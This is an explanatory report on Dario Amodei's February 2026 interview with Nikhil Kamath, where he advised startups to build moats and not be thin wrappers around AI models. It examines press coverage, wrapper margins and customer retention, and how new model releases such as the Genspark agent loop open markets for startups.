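# Dario Amodei's warning about AI "wrappers" and his advice on businesses that can survive AI progress

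## What Amodei told Kamath about wrappers and moats

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In an interview released on 24 February 2026, he told the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath that a startup should not "just be a wrapper" around a model like his. A wrapper is a product that sends its users' requests to someone else's model. Amodei said a business needs a moat, meaning an advantage that stops rivals from copying it or taking its customers, and he suggested some fields where a young company might find one. Anthropic has a stake in this advice because it sells its models to the kind of company he was advising and also sells finished products that compete with some of those companies.

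Amodei trained as a biophysicist, worked on AI at Baidu and Google, and led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Kamath, the host, co-founded the stockbroker Zerodha and the investment firm Gruhas, according to his show notes for the episode. He makes the podcast *People by WTF* for would-be entrepreneurs.

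Amodei and Kamath met in Bangalore. Fortune (2026) printed a photograph of Amodei at Anthropic's Builder Summit in the city on 16 February, so they probably recorded the conversation during the same trip. Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026) lists its length as an hour and eight minutes. The Singju Post (2026) published a transcript. Press quotations have "be just a wrapper" and "gonna" where the transcript has "just be a wrapper" and "going to", which suggests that the transcriber tidied the speech a little.

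### How a product on top of a model works

Suppose a startup sells an application that explains leases to shopkeepers. A shopkeeper uploads a lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent in March. The application combines the question and the lease with a prompt, which contains the startup's prewritten instructions to answer in plain Kannada, quote the clause, and say so if the lease doesn't cover the question. It sends all of this to Anthropic through an API, a paid connection that lets one company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The application then displays Claude's answer, and the shopkeeper may never learn which model wrote it.

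Anthropic then bills the startup by the token, a small unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. It charges for both the text sent to the model and the text the model produces, so a forty-page lease costs more to process than a one-page lease, even if the answer is a single sentence. The startup pays this bill from what it charges the shopkeeper.

People in the industry picture all this as a stack, with chips at the bottom. Above them are frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train and sell access to. The products on top form the application layer. A first-party product is a finished product that a model maker sells directly to users. Anthropic's best-known example is Claude Code, which programmers use to have Claude write and change software.

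Companies in the application layer can add very little to the model or a great deal. If the lease service is just a prompt and a text box, people usually call it a thin wrapper. If it also has a link to the land registry, records of ten years of rent disputes and lawyers who take responsibility for each answer, few people would call it a wrapper, even though it still makes the same request to Claude. There is no agreed boundary between the two.

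### The exchange

Kamath asked, on behalf of "the aspiring entrepreneur in India", what real opportunity AI offered. Amodei pointed to the application layer. He said Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, and each one makes possible some product that would have failed on a weaker model. He urged people to ask what they could make with an API that others could not. He also said Anthropic's users and revenue in India had doubled since his previous visit, in October.

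Kamath wasn't satisfied. He described Anthropic as a company worth about $380 billion with about $15 billion of revenue, and asked Amodei to imagine that someone in JP Nagar, a neighbourhood of Bangalore, had built a successful application on Claude. He suggested that Anthropic would want that revenue for itself and would improve on the application in ways the founder never could, and he asked what would stop it. Friends of his at Harvey, a legal AI company that had built on OpenAI's models, had told him of a similar worry about OpenAI.

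Amodei began with advice he said he would give to basically any business: "establish a moat". He would not recommend prompting Claude "a little bit", or putting "a little bit of a UI" (user interface) around it. He said the founder of such a product "shouldn't be worried about Anthropic in particular eating that revenue", because "anyone can eat that revenue", and that it was "not super valuable" to begin with.

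Amodei said other fields also have moats, where a startup can do things that Anthropic would find difficult and doesn't want to specialise in. Many API customers work on biological discovery. Amodei is a biologist, but most people at Anthropic are AI scientists or work in product, sales or marketing, and he thought it would be "really inefficient" for the company to do that work itself. He made the same argument about financial services, where a business needs to know a lot to comply with regulation.

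But Amodei also said, "We're not going to promise never to build first-party products," and added that Anthropic should be honest about it. Claude Code had started as an internal tool. Anthropic's staff write code themselves, which he thought gave them a special insight into how to use models for coding and had made them "very strong competitors" in that field. He did not think this would generalise "to every possible industry".

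Amodei's answer separated business ideas by whether Anthropic's own staff do that kind of work. A lack of such staff may make Anthropic prefer to stay out of a field, but it doesn't prevent the company from entering. A company that lacks biologists can hire some, and work that looks inefficient at one size may look sensible at another. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Regulation might protect a business better, since the rules bind a large entrant as much as a small one, but Amodei also based that example on what made sense for Anthropic.

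His answer also did not address the case Kamath had described, an application that already worked. A founder can build much more than a prompt and a text box, and sell it quickly, without being in a field that a model maker would find awkward, such as biology or finance. The Free Press Journal's *'Claude AI Killed My Startup'* describes one such company, Ryze, whose AI managed advertising campaigns automatically. Ryze signed up hundreds of customers in two months and closed 70 per cent of its deals. Then Claude and Manus, another AI product, each added a feature that connected them to Meta's advertising system, and Ryze's close rate fell to 20 per cent. The story supports Amodei's "anyone", since two companies released the feature, but one of them was Anthropic, and the headline blames Claude.

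Amodei also left open the possibility of first-party products outside code. Earlier in the conversation, Kamath had asked whether Anthropic would need to build its own email and chat. Amodei said he didn't think it needed to build all of those things, and that Anthropic was in many ways "a platform company" on which others build, "even though we sometimes also build things ourselves". But he didn't rule out reworking email or spreadsheets if the existing tools turned out not to suit AI.

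### Which protection answered which question

Moats came up in several parts of the interview, and Kamath's questions were not always about startups. The first three rows of the table below concern India's large IT services companies, which build, connect and maintain software for other organisations. The last two concern a young person choosing what to study or where to work.

| Kamath's question | What Amodei named in reply |
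|---|---|
| What is India's role, given its IT services industry? | Knowledge of the Indian market, the ability to sell there, specific know-how |
| What becomes of those companies once the tools need no operator? | Work in the physical world; relationships with people and institutions; knowing how institutions work; moats that nobody has thought of yet |
| Won't AI agents take over the relationships as well? | Human contact, as with radiologists, who he said now talk patients through their scans |
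| What can an aspiring entrepreneur do in AI? | Products that each new model makes possible; things that others cannot make |
| What stops Anthropic from taking a successful startup's revenue? | Expertise in biology; knowledge of financial regulation |
| Which industries and skills have some runway left? | Human-centred tasks; design; knowing what users want; managing teams of AI models; the physical world |
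| Which profession, leaving out physical work? | Building on AI; the semiconductor supply chain; human-centred professions; critical thinking |

Amodei praised the "big web of relationships" that consulting firms have spent decades building. A 25-year-old founder in JP Nagar has no such web, so telling her that relationships will matter more is close to telling her that the incumbents will win. Of all the protections on the list, Amodei offered only biology and financial regulation when asked what would keep Anthropic from taking a startup's revenue.

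Amodei did not name proprietary data as a moat, though founders often count it as one. He discussed data only as an ingredient in training models, and said that static data was becoming less important than data a model creates for itself by trial and error. Kamath suggested that businesses could keep more of their revenue by building on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Amodei did not support this defence either, replying that customers care so strongly about quality that, within a range, "price doesn't matter that much". He may be right, but his company sells expensive models and so has an interest in making this argument.

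Amodei said these protections might not last, but he gave no dates. Kamath doubted that relationships would stay human once AI agents handled most conversations, and Amodei partly agreed. He said that in the long run AI might do basically everything better than most people, including robotics and "the human touch", and called this "possible, maybe even likely". In the meantime, he advised watching what AI does today and adapting one step at a time.

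### How the press reported it

One article did much to spread Amodei's remark about wrappers. Infinity Compliance hosts the text, and Telecomlive's *Here's what Anthropic's Dario Amodei says startups should not be doing* appears to have the same headline and opening. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, may have published the original, though neither site credits it.

Telecomlive's article quotes Amodei almost correctly, but a small omission changes his meaning. In the transcript, Amodei tells founders they needn't worry about Anthropic in particular, since anyone could take a wrapper's revenue. The article drops the part about Anthropic and joins the sentences around it, so the quotation goes straight from the missing moat to "anyone can eat that revenue". The article's opening line says wrappers "could lose out to large language models (LLMs) such as Claude and ChatGPT", whereas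 Amodei had said a wrapper is vulnerable to any competitor, including the next startup.

Infinity Compliance makes a similar mistake about first-party products. It says Amodei "specified" that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would want to build such products, in competition with their own clients, to increase revenue. Amodei declined to rule out such products for Anthropic, but he didn't speak for OpenAI, and the revenue motive came from Kamath's question.

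The article also merges separate answers. It says Amodei urged startups towards domain expertise, regulatory knowledge and "industry integration", but he had described integration as a strength of IT services companies. It also says that engineering will outlast coding because it requires relationships and a feel for institutions. Amodei did say that AI would take over coding first and that software engineering would take longer, but he expected AI to do software engineering from end to end as well, and his comments about institutions came from his answer on IT services. The article correctly notes that Anthropic already had a version of Claude for financial services. Amodei had mentioned it himself, well before he told Kamath that finance made no sense for the company.

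The article defines a wrapper as an application or platform built on AI infrastructure, and mentions the search company Perplexity as something similar. Amodei never named Perplexity, and that definition would include every biology company that uses Anthropic's API, the kind of business he held up as an example. In the transcript, he describes a product with a little prompting and a little interface. He didn't use the word "thin", though "thin wrapper" is a fair name for such a product.

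Other outlets varied in accuracy. New India Abroad's *Nikhil Kamath, Anthropic CEO on AI’s biotech impact* correctly quotes Amodei's prediction of a biotech "renaissance". He made it when Kamath asked him for an industry to invest in, so he was forecasting growth, not addressing whether a biotech startup is safe from Anthropic. FinTech BizNews' *Anthropic CEO’s Insights On AI’s Next Frontier, Biotech Acceleration & Data* attributes Kamath's line about synthetic data, "You're creating the data", to Amodei. Builder's Tech Brief's *Anthropic leader warns on misuse of Claude* is the least accurate. Its headline is about misuse, and it claims that superficial applications carry ethical as well as commercial risks. Amodei's only objection to wrappers in the exchange with Kamath was that they are poor businesses.

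### The claim that most AI startups are wrappers

The article on Infinity Compliance adds that 70 to 80 per cent of the world's 90,000 or so AI startups are wrappers. Amodei didn't give these figures, though readers may easily attribute them to him. The article credits the number of startups to Ascendix, a consulting firm that specialises in Salesforce's software, and the percentage to unnamed "media reports".

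*Investigation Reveals 73% of Funded AI Startups Are Repackaged ChatGPT and Claude*, by the pseudonymous writer kllrnohj, summarises an investigation of 200 funded startups. The investigator monitored network traffic, decompiled code and traced API calls, and found that 73 per cent of the startups were running other companies' models with an extra interface on top. Only the similar figure connects this investigation to the "media reports".

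Even if it were the origin, it would be too weak to support the figure. An application normally calls a model from its own servers, and an outsider watching a web page's traffic can't see those requests, so the method probably involved a lot of inference. Startups that have raised money are not a fair sample of all startups, and even a perfectly random sample of 200 would leave an error of about six percentage points either way. More importantly, the percentage depends on how one defines a wrapper. If every product that relies on someone else's model counts, 80 per cent could well be too low. Nobody seems to have counted the products that fit Amodei's narrower description, and the figure is best left out of any argument about how many companies are at risk.

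### Krieger's earlier version, and Anthropic's interest in the advice

Amodei was repeating something close to Anthropic's standard advice. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram who was then Anthropic's chief product officer, answered a similar question in June 2025 on *Lenny's Podcast*, a show about building technology products. Asked where founders could build without a model maker putting them out of business, Krieger recommended deep knowledge of a particular industry and an unusually close understanding of its customers. He also saw room for startups that try a quite different way of interacting with AI. Amodei also recommended industry knowledge but said nothing in favour of new interfaces. The two positions are compatible, since a new way of working with a model is more than "a little bit of a UI", but a founder who had heard only Amodei might drop a good idea for a new interface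 too early.

Amodei gave much the same advice four months after Bangalore. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview, he said that some of the moats around subscription software will disappear, while customer relationships and expertise in a field will remain. He expected the software industry to grow but its existing companies' share of it to shrink.

Anthropic has good commercial reasons to give this advice. Every application that succeeds on Claude buys tokens, and a specialised company that keeps its customers for years will buy more than a wrapper that folds after six months. The advice also steers founders away from general-purpose tools, where Anthropic sells its own products. Amodei also warned founders by publicly refusing to promise that Anthropic would stay out of their markets, which makes it harder to accuse the company of bad faith if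 it enters them later. These motives don't make the advice wrong, since a supplier's interests can coincide with its customers' for quite a while. And if Amodei had only wanted to sell tokens, he would have had no need to discourage wrappers, which buy tokens too.

Amodei took a risk by saying that biology and finance make no sense for Anthropic. Startups in those fields may now plan on the company staying out, and any move it makes there will look like a reversal. Krieger, now at Anthropic Labs according to Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, has since described a looser rule. He left the board of the design software company Figma after Anthropic launched a design tool, and in Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code* he explains that Anthropic ships first-party products when they "say something new". That rule would let Anthropic into any field where it has a fresh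 idea, whereas Amodei's reasoning in Bangalore limited it to work that its own people do and understand.

Customers who come to fear their supplier can switch to another model maker or to an open-weight model. By late July 2026, Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026) was reporting growing distrust of Anthropic among startup founders and researchers. Their complaints included its competitive tactics, the guardrails on its models, and its lack of support for open-weight models.

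## Why a thin wrapper earns little and is easily replaced

In its thinnest form, the lease service for shopkeepers is a prompt and a text box. The startup owns the page design, the prompt and its name. It rents the model, which reads the lease and works out the answer. Most of what the shopkeeper values therefore comes from Anthropic, which sets the price, decides when to retire an old version, and rents the same model to anyone else who wants it.

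The startup's own part is easy to reproduce. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, writes that a frontier model could rebuild some startups' products from a single prompt, now or within six months. He runs Kalepa, an AI company in insurance, so he has an interest in the idea that specialists will outlast everyone else. But he is surely right about thin wrappers. A good prompt may take weeks of trial and error, but it is only a few pages of text. The startup's name is worth something if shopkeepers recommend it to each other, but a service that opened in the spring has had little time to earn a reputation.

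### How the revenue disappears

A rival can rent the same model and copy the service. Its answers will be about as good, so the easiest way for it to win customers is to charge less. The shopkeeper can also skip the startup and upload the lease directly to Claude or ChatGPT. Or a model maker can add lease-checking to its own product, where millions of people will come across it without looking for it.

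*有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (祝, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, describes how a tool for writing academic papers lost its customers to chatbots. In 2023 the tool spent 0.1 to 0.2 yuan to generate a paper and sold it for about 70 yuan. It took in about 10 million yuan that year, roughly half of it net profit. Growth stopped in 2024. By 2025 the chatbots Kimi and DeepSeek were writing long texts cheaply or for free. Students no longer needed the tool, so its high margin did not protect it, and its revenue fell from tens of thousands of yuan a day to a few hundred, then to nothing.

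Model makers can also overtake a product faster than its founder expects. Zhang Jiayuan, who founded the code search engine Devv, thought he had a year or two before AI that writes code made search less important, but according to 祝, he had six months. Another founder raised more than a million dollars for a tool that turned plain-language descriptions into automated workflows. A month later, AI agents began to include "skills", reusable instructions for particular tasks. The tool later earned several hundred thousand dollars in its best month, and 70 to 80 per cent of its customers renewed. But investors had decided that skills would replace it, and the founder couldn't raise another round.

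### The gross margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It has to cover salaries, advertising and all other expenses before there is any profit. Mature cloud software usually has a gross margin of around 70 per cent because one more user adds little to the server bill, but a wrapper company pays for the model every time somebody uses its product.

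Here is an invented example. The lease service charges $20 a month. An average customer uses $12 worth of tokens and costs another $2 in hosting, payment fees and support. A rival then offers the same thing for $16, and the startup has to match it. The last row shows a model maker selling the service itself, assuming the model costs it $6 to run.

| Seller | Price | Cost of the model | Other serving costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
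|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup, before the rival | $20 | $12 | $2 | $6 | 30% |
| Startup, after the rival | $16 | $12 | $2 | $2 | 12.5% |
| Model maker | $16 | $6 | $2 | $8 | 50% |

The price fell by a fifth and the startup lost two-thirds of its gross profit, because its costs stayed the same. The model maker could cut the price to $14, where the startup earns nothing, and still keep $6 per customer.

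The real gap in costs may be wider. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, by 许, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied Anthropic's filing for its share sale and put the company's gross margin on running models at 85 per cent. At that rate, $12 worth of tokens would cost Anthropic $1.80. But this is an average across the business, and SemiAnalysis put what it called the margin on computing much lower, at 41 per cent. For any one product, the same $12 worth of tokens could cost Anthropic well over $1.80.

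A model maker gains less from its cost advantage when the wrapper it would replace runs on its own model. In the example, Anthropic already earns $6 from each of the startup's customers through the API bill. If it takes over a customer at $16, it earns $8 but loses that $6, so it gains only $2, from which it must pay its own salespeople. If the startup runs on OpenAI's model, Anthropic has no API revenue to lose and gains the full $8. On price alone, a wrapper is therefore more at risk from the model makers it doesn't use than from its own supplier. This fits Amodei's remark that "anyone" could take the revenue.

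Monasterio expects Anthropic to move into its customers' markets anyway. Anthropic's filing lists about $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and he argues that a company with such large obligations has to grow quickly wherever it can. He also criticizes startups that lose money on every customer and wait for cheaper models to make them profitable, since cheaper models help their competitors too. If the $12 in the example fell to $6 for everyone, a rival could charge $10 and still make its $2.

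Something similar happened to Chinese companies that build video tools after the release of Seedance 2.0, a leading video model. The model cost about one yuan per second of video, with little discount for volume. 祝 reports that the application companies normally made a gross margin of about 30 per cent on paying users. Then some began subsidizing heavily to win customers. Once free trials and marketing to video creators are included, hardly any company in the field had a positive margin.

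### Growth that costs money

Early in 2026, Kuse, an AI workspace for documents and notes, was gaining more than ten thousand users a day, and its founder, Wu Xiankun, was trying to slow that growth. Each new user received a trial credit worth several dollars, and Kuse had to pay model makers and cloud companies for the usage it covered. If the credit was worth $3, ten thousand sign-ups could use up $30,000 in a day. Paying users didn't help much, because they were also expensive to serve. 祝 reports that Kuse changed its prices several times before its gross margin rose slightly above zero.

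Kuse had no outside investors to cover the losses, and Wu didn't want any. He saw little point in growing if the extra revenue went to his suppliers. In August 2025, Kuse had announced that it reached $9 million of annual recurring revenue (ARR) in 60 days. Companies usually calculate ARR by projecting a recent month's subscriptions over a year. Wu now thinks the label flatters companies like his, which he sees as reselling tokens much as a shop resells goods. He points out that $10 million in yearly sales would be unremarkable for an online shop.

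Perplexity, the AI search company, had investors and chose to grow. Its 2024 accounts show revenue of $34 million and spending of at least $57 million on AI models, Amazon's cloud and other web services, according to The Information's *What's Helping Perplexity's 60% Gross Profit Margin*. About $33 million of that spending went on non-paying users, who were on the free version or a trial. Perplexity recorded this $33 million as research and development, according to The Deep Dive's *Did Perplexity Fudge Its Numbers?* (2025), so the expense did not reduce its reported gross margin of about 60 per cent.

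A 60 per cent margin on $34 million implies direct costs of about $14 million. Adding the $33 million brings costs to about $47 million and the margin to roughly minus 37 per cent. A company could reasonably leave free users out of the calculation by treating them as a form of advertising, but it's harder to see how answering their questions counts as research. Perplexity had to pay these costs however it classified them, and The Information's *For Google Challenger Perplexity, Growth Comes at a High Cost* puts its cash losses for the year at about $65 million.

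Low margins are common among the fastest-growing AI companies. *The State of AI 2025*, a report by the venture capital firm Bessemer (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), divides twenty successful AI startups into two groups. The ten "Supernovas" reached about $40 million of annual recurring revenue in their first year of sales, with an average gross margin of about 25 per cent. The "Shooting Stars" reached about $3 million, with margins near 60 per cent. The report notes that Supernovas often add so little to the underlying model that critics could call them thin wrappers.

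The Supernovas still earn more in dollars. Bessemer Venture Partners' *State of AI 2025* (2025), the slides for the same research, gives second-year ARR of $125 million for a Supernova and $12 million for a Shooting Star. At their respective margins, a Supernova makes about $31 million of gross profit and a Shooting Star about $7 million. A large business can earn a lot on a thin margin if its customers stay. Bessemer chose its twenty companies because they were doing well, so the average wrapper probably has a margin below 25 per cent. Even Cursor, a coding tool in Bessemer's sample, had a gross margin of minus 23 per cent in the quarter to January 2026, by 祝's account.

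Surveys of ordinary business software show much higher margins. High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* found a median software gross margin of 75 per cent at AI-native companies, which built their products around AI, and 80 per cent at companies that had added AI to existing products. These companies may use the model for a small part of an expensive service. If the lease service cost $200 a month because it came with a lawyer's advice, the lawyer would be a significant cost and the $12 for tokens would hardly matter.

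### How many customers stay

Poyar, in *The AI churn wave*, compared about 200 AI-native companies with some 3,300 other software companies in 2025. He measured gross revenue retention, the share of revenue that a company keeps from its existing customers over a year, without counting anyone who starts to spend more. The median AI-native company kept 40 per cent. Price made a great difference:

| Monthly price of the AI product | Revenue kept after a year |
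|---|---|
| Under $50 | 23% |
| $50 to $249 | 45% |
| Over $250 | 70% |

The most expensive AI products kept about as much revenue as business software in the same sample, but business software kept more in other samples. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone* reports median gross revenue retention of 84 per cent for private business software companies in 2025, down from 88 per cent.

The lease service charges $20 a month, so it belongs in the first row. If it loses customers at a steady rate and keeps 23 per cent after a year, the average customer stays for a little under nine months. At a gross profit of $6 a month, each customer is worth about $52 before any other expenses, and the startup can't afford to spend more than that to win one. After the price cut, the figure falls to about $17, which doesn't buy much advertising. This is only a rough guide, because customers tend to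 leave early or stay for a long time.

Phone apps show a similar pattern. RevenueCat, whose software manages app subscriptions, found that AI apps kept 21.1 per cent of annual subscribers, against 30.7 per cent for other apps, according to PPC Land's *AI apps earn 41% more per user but churn 30% faster*. On monthly plans, 6.1 per cent of AI subscribers were still paying after a year. AI apps did earn more from each paying user in the first year, a median of $30.16 against $21.37, so people will pay for AI, at least for a while. Across all apps, 95 per cent of people who cancel an annual subscription never return, according to RevenueCat figures reported by 9to5Mac.

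Poyar's figures for 2025 show that the median AI-native company kept 48 per cent of its revenue and the median consumer software company 49 per cent, even with customers' extra spending included. These figures don't support the more optimistic view of some investors. Moore (2025), in *The Great Expansion*, written for the venture capital firm a16z, argued that AI had transformed revenue retention in consumer software, which had previously lost customers routinely.

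None of this research separates thin wrappers from other AI products. Poyar's 200 companies presumably include some that train their own models, and RevenueCat's apps may use AI for anything from tutoring to retouching photographs. Low price is the closest proxy for thinness in the data, but it's a poor one because cheap software loses customers quickly with or without AI. Still, Poyar found that AI products under $50 did about 20 percentage points worse than other software at the same price, so price alone doesn't explain their results. He blames how easy wrappers are to cancel, as well as people who pay for a month out of curiosity.

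### Mowry's warning

Darren Mowry, who leads Google's work with startups, gave the same advice in February 2026, within days of Amodei's interview with Kamath. He said wrappers should have their "check engine light" on, and that the industry has little patience left for companies that leave all the work to the model and are "almost white-labeling" it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google VP Predicts Shakeout* reports that he wanted founders to have "deep, wide moats", either across many industries or in a specific one. Google also sells models, so Mowry was in much the same position as Amodei.

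Mowry was harsher about aggregators, which offer several companies' models through one interface or API. He told founders to stay out of that business. He compared it with the early years of Amazon's cloud, when startups resold Amazon's computing with easier billing and support. Amazon later built its own tools for business customers, and most of the resellers were no longer needed.

TechRadar's *Bad news*, an opinion piece by the consultant Jeff McMillan, describes how the large cloud companies absorbed the businesses that sold management and monitoring tools for their servers. But thousands of companies that sold finished applications prospered on those same servers without owning any. By this comparison, the lease service is safer than an aggregator, because it sells shopkeepers an answer they want rather than easier access to a supplier. Wrappers are still likely to have a harder time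 than the cloud-era application companies did, because a model, unlike a rented server, can answer questions about leases, and its maker also sells a chatbot to the shopkeeper.

### Who gets the money

In May 2026, The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* put the combined annualized revenue of 34 leading AI startups at nearly $80 billion, more than twice as much as six months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI earned 89 per cent of it, leaving about $9 billion for the other 32, including Perplexity, Cursor and the voice company ElevenLabs.

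The total probably counts some money twice. When a customer pays the lease service $20 and the service pays Anthropic $12, the two companies together report $32 in revenue, although the customer spent only $20. Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, notes that most AI applications use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models at least in part, so there must be a good deal of this double counting among the 34.

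The double counting can't change the result much, though. If the other 32 companies had passed all of their $9 billion on to Anthropic and OpenAI, customers would really have spent about $71 billion. Some $62 billion of that, or about 88 per cent, would have gone straight to the two labs. If the money that reached the labs through applications also counted towards their share, that share would be above 89 per cent.

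The choice of companies matters more. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* points out that the analysis leaves out public companies. Microsoft had earned at least $6 billion from its Copilot applications, and firms such as Salesforce and ServiceNow were on course for billions from AI features. Many of these companies buy models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total includes their payments to the labs but not their own sales. Some of the labs' revenue also goes to partners, with OpenAI owing Microsoft 20 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is good evidence that the two labs earn far more than other AI startups, but it's a poor measure of how customers divide their spending between models and applications.

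Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, tried to estimate how gross profit is divided among power stations, data centres, companies that rent out chips, companies that run models, and applications. Applications had the largest share, at 40 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for running the model. But Tunguz, a venture capitalist, assumed that applications have a gross margin of 40 per cent. If their margin is instead the 25 per cent that Bessemer found among its Supernovas, and his other figures are unchanged, their share of the profit drops to a quarter.

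### What a wrapper can become

Defenders of wrappers say the word describes how a product starts. Plenty of good companies begin with something easy to copy because that is the quickest way to find out whether anyone wants it. Anish Acharya, a partner at a16z, takes this view in 华尔街见闻's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026). He argues that models change too fast for founders to predict which advantage will matter, so they do better to release a product quickly and then build up data, relationships with users and improvements.

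The lease service might do this by keeping a record of every lease it has read. After two years, the record would show which clauses the landlords on a given street usually give up, and the service could remind a shopkeeper that her renewal is due in June. A rival with the same model and prompt would not have this record. Bennett and colleagues think memory and context of this kind may become the new moats, because changing to another product would feel like starting over. They also note that model makers are working on memory themselves.

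Distribution is another advantage a company can add later. In July 2025, Perplexity arranged for the Indian telecoms company Airtel to offer all 360 million of its customers a free year of the paid version. According to Sacra, Perplexity's revenue from Indian app purchases and subscriptions rose by roughly 60 per cent between February and mid-August 2026, as the first free years ended. None of those years can have ended before July, so something else must have contributed. Perplexity's total revenue passed $500 million a year in 2026, about fifteen times the 2024 figure. Its costs have no doubt risen too, and the growth alone doesn't show that it now makes money on its users.

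Poyar's data partly supports the defenders. The AI-native companies that did best kept about twice as much revenue as those at an early stage, and across software in general he credits much of the improvement to companies changing as they grew. But he also says selection may play a part, since companies with loyal customers are more likely to get big. With only about fifty AI companies in each group, his data isn't enough to show which explanation matters more.

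Kuse organised its product around folders before OpenAI's Codex did, and connected to the chat service Slack before Anthropic released a similar tool. Each lead lasted a few months, which Wu told 祝 was too short to build the habits and revenue Kuse needed to escape the model makers. So even if a founder is right to build the moat after launch, there may not be time to finish it.

A study could decide between the two views by following the same companies from launch, including the ones that fail, to see whether customers who join in the third year stay longer than those who joined in the first. Margins would have to include the cost of free users, because otherwise a company could keep customers by giving away tokens and still look healthy. The most useful moment to watch is when a model maker adds the same feature. Ryze, the advertising startup, closed far fewer deals after Claude and Manus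 did so, but those deals were with new customers, who had no reason to prefer it. If its existing customers stayed at the same price, Ryze had built something in its two months that Claude couldn't easily replace.

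## What each new model release opens to startups

Before warning against wrappers, Amodei encouraged Kamath's audience to look for new products they could build with each model Anthropic releases, every two or three months. Some people expect models sold through an API, as Anthropic's are, to become a commodity like wheat or petrol, with sellers offering much the same thing and buyers choosing by price. Amodei thinks they overlook an "expanding sphere of what is possible with AI". In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls the API business "constantly in motion" and concludes that it "doesn't get commoditized".

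A founder who believes this should keep a list of products that almost work, and try them again whenever a model comes out.

### Why a small improvement can make a product work

Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task step by step using software tools, needs 20 steps to make a slide deck. It has to find the figures, write the text, lay out the pages and check the result, and one failed step spoils the deck. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent.

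| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Now suppose an office worker takes an hour to make the deck by hand and ten minutes to check one. With the weaker agent, she checks every deck and redoes 64 per cent of them, so each takes about 48 minutes on average and she saves 12. With the better agent, each takes about 21 minutes and she saves 39. She might well pay for the better agent and cancel the weaker one after a week.

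The agent can also succeed more often by catching its own mistakes. If it fails 5 per cent of steps but notices and repairs half of those failures, its overall success rate rises from 36 to 60 per cent. These figures apply if one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice a confusing request tends to cause several failures, so failures cluster in the hard jobs and more of the easy ones finish without errors than the table indicates.

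### Genspark and the agent loop

Genspark, a startup in Palo Alto, California, sells an AI workspace that makes slides, spreadsheets and documents for office workers. It launched in June 2024 as a search engine and reached 5 million users, according to VentureBeat's *How a vibe working approach at Genspark tripled ARR growth*. Its engineers had fixed the steps of a search in advance, much as other AI search companies did: expand the keywords, fetch the top results, rank them and summarise. This worked for simple questions but failed on technical comparisons and long research.

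Kay Zhu, Genspark's co-founder and chief technology officer, had wanted since 2023 to let the model choose the steps. In an agent loop, the model picks a tool, reads the result and repeats until it decides the job is done. Zhu tried the loop on every new frontier model for two years, he recalls in Anthropic's customer story *Genspark's Super Agent orchestrates 150+ tools with Claude*. The models went in circles, hit the same error repeatedly, or kept going when they had enough information to stop. Early in 2025, he tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 at home. It stopped when it should, and when a tool returned an error it looked for another way. "With every other model, we had to predefine every step," Zhu says in a set of founder profiles on Anthropic's website.

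Genspark rewrote its product around the loop and released it as Super Agent on 2 April 2025, less than six weeks after Sonnet 3.7 came out. Genspark says its annual recurring revenue reached $10 million in nine days and $36 million by 19 May. Sacra's *Genspark* estimates that it was $85 million at the end of 2025 and $250 million in March 2026.

Anthropic publishes customer stories to sell Claude, and Zhu is the only source for the two years of failed tests. VentureBeat's account supports the outline of the story, in which the company changed direction and replaced a rigid search product with a product powered by Claude. But VentureBeat also reports that Super Agent uses nine models, including some from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so Claude seems to have made the loop possible without doing all the work in it.

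Genspark's revenue is less certain. Sacra puts it at about 100,000 paying seats and its team plans at $30 a month, which would come to only $36 million a year. Either most of the money comes from other plans and extra usage, or one of these numbers is wrong. Even the lowest figure would be a lot of revenue for a product that Zhu couldn't get to work a few months earlier.

### How long a head start lasts

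Anyone could buy access to Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent in mid-July 2025, three and a half months after Super Agent's release. Genspark responded by offering users $100 for each case in which ChatGPT made a better financial presentation than its own product, and users found 429. These cases show that ChatGPT was already sometimes better, but without the number of attempts, they don't show which product was better overall.

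Some startups also see a model before others do. Replit, whose product lets people create software by describing it, gets early research previews from Anthropic and releases its own version on the day the model launches. A founder in JP Nagar who starts work that morning is already behind Replit. Max Junestrand, who runs the legal AI company Legora, compares each new model to a rising tide and says his company is building the boats, but his competitors also have products that benefit from new models.

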